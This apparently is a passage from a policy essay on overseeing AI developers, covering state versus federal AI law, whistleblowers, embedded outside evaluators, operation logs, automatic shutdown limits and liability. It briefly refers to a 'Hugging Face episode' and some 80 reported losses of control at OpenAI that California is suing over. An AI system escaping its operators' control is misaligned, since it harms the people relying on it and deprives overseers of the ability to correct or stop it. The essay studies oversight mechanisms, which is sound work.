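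Developers also object to following different rules in different states. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national rule would be simpler, but overriding the state laws before such a rule exists would prolong secrecy.

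#### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

California's law protects employees who work on managing catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Engineers and contractors with other jobs may have to rely on more general laws. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. Neither law offers rewards, though in American fraud cases rewards seemed to bring forward more employees than protection alone. Companies worry that employees will leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but a law can limit that risk by directing reports to a regulator with secure facilities.

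Outside evaluators embedded in a company could find problems that no employee reports, and could settle some disputes about what the evidence means. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code goes further and asks for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but either company could reverse its decision.

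Developers object that outside evaluators create security risks and slow development. Critics worry that an evaluator who depends on the company for access and money will be too polite. OpenAI let outside groups examine only one week of the Hugging Face episode. The C8 Science Panel, which DuPont paid for but did not control, is a better model.

#### Logs and automatic limits

From December 2027, the EU will require many high-risk AI systems to log their operation automatically. Companies will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs should help after a sudden failure, but six months is far too short for a diffuse harm like Instagram's, which took years to reach a trial.

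Longer retention would threaten people's privacy, because the logs can contain their medical questions or private conversations. In 2025 a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the company objected that this broke its promises to those users. One compromise would be to keep detailed records of an agent's actions for years but delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner.

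An automatic limit can stop a system before anyone understands the fault, as circuit breakers do in share trading. The EU will require high-risk AI systems to have a way for people to stop them, but a person must still notice the problem and decide to act. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely.

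Automatic limits also stop systems that are working properly. Suppose a limit trips 100 times a year, 99 of them are false alarms, and each stoppage costs $10,000. The limit costs $1 million a year, so it is worth having if the one real fault would have done more than $1 million of damage. A trading firm that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in an hour can easily justify that. Setting a limit on a harm like worsening body image is much harder, because there is no simple number to monitor.

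#### Liability

Liability shortens disputes over evidence by making it more expensive to keep doing harm while they continue. California is suing OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 or so reported losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, too little to deter anyone, but they could be enormous if it counted every customer the company misled, as the state might prefer.

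The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court can presume its product was defective. Claimants will have up to 25 years to sue over injuries that are slow to appear. These rules would have helped many asbestos workers, but someone with a common illness will still have to show that the product caused it.

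Opponents of strict liability say it could make useful AI too risky to deploy, especially if insurers will not cover it. Blycha and colleagues share this concern. Another problem is that a small developer could cause far more damage than it could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on it.

Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through special companies with identifiable human owners, and that every legally significant action carry the company's digital certificate. This would make it easier to find out who was responsible. But unless the law also required these companies to hold enough money or insurance, victims could identify the right defendant and still not be paid.
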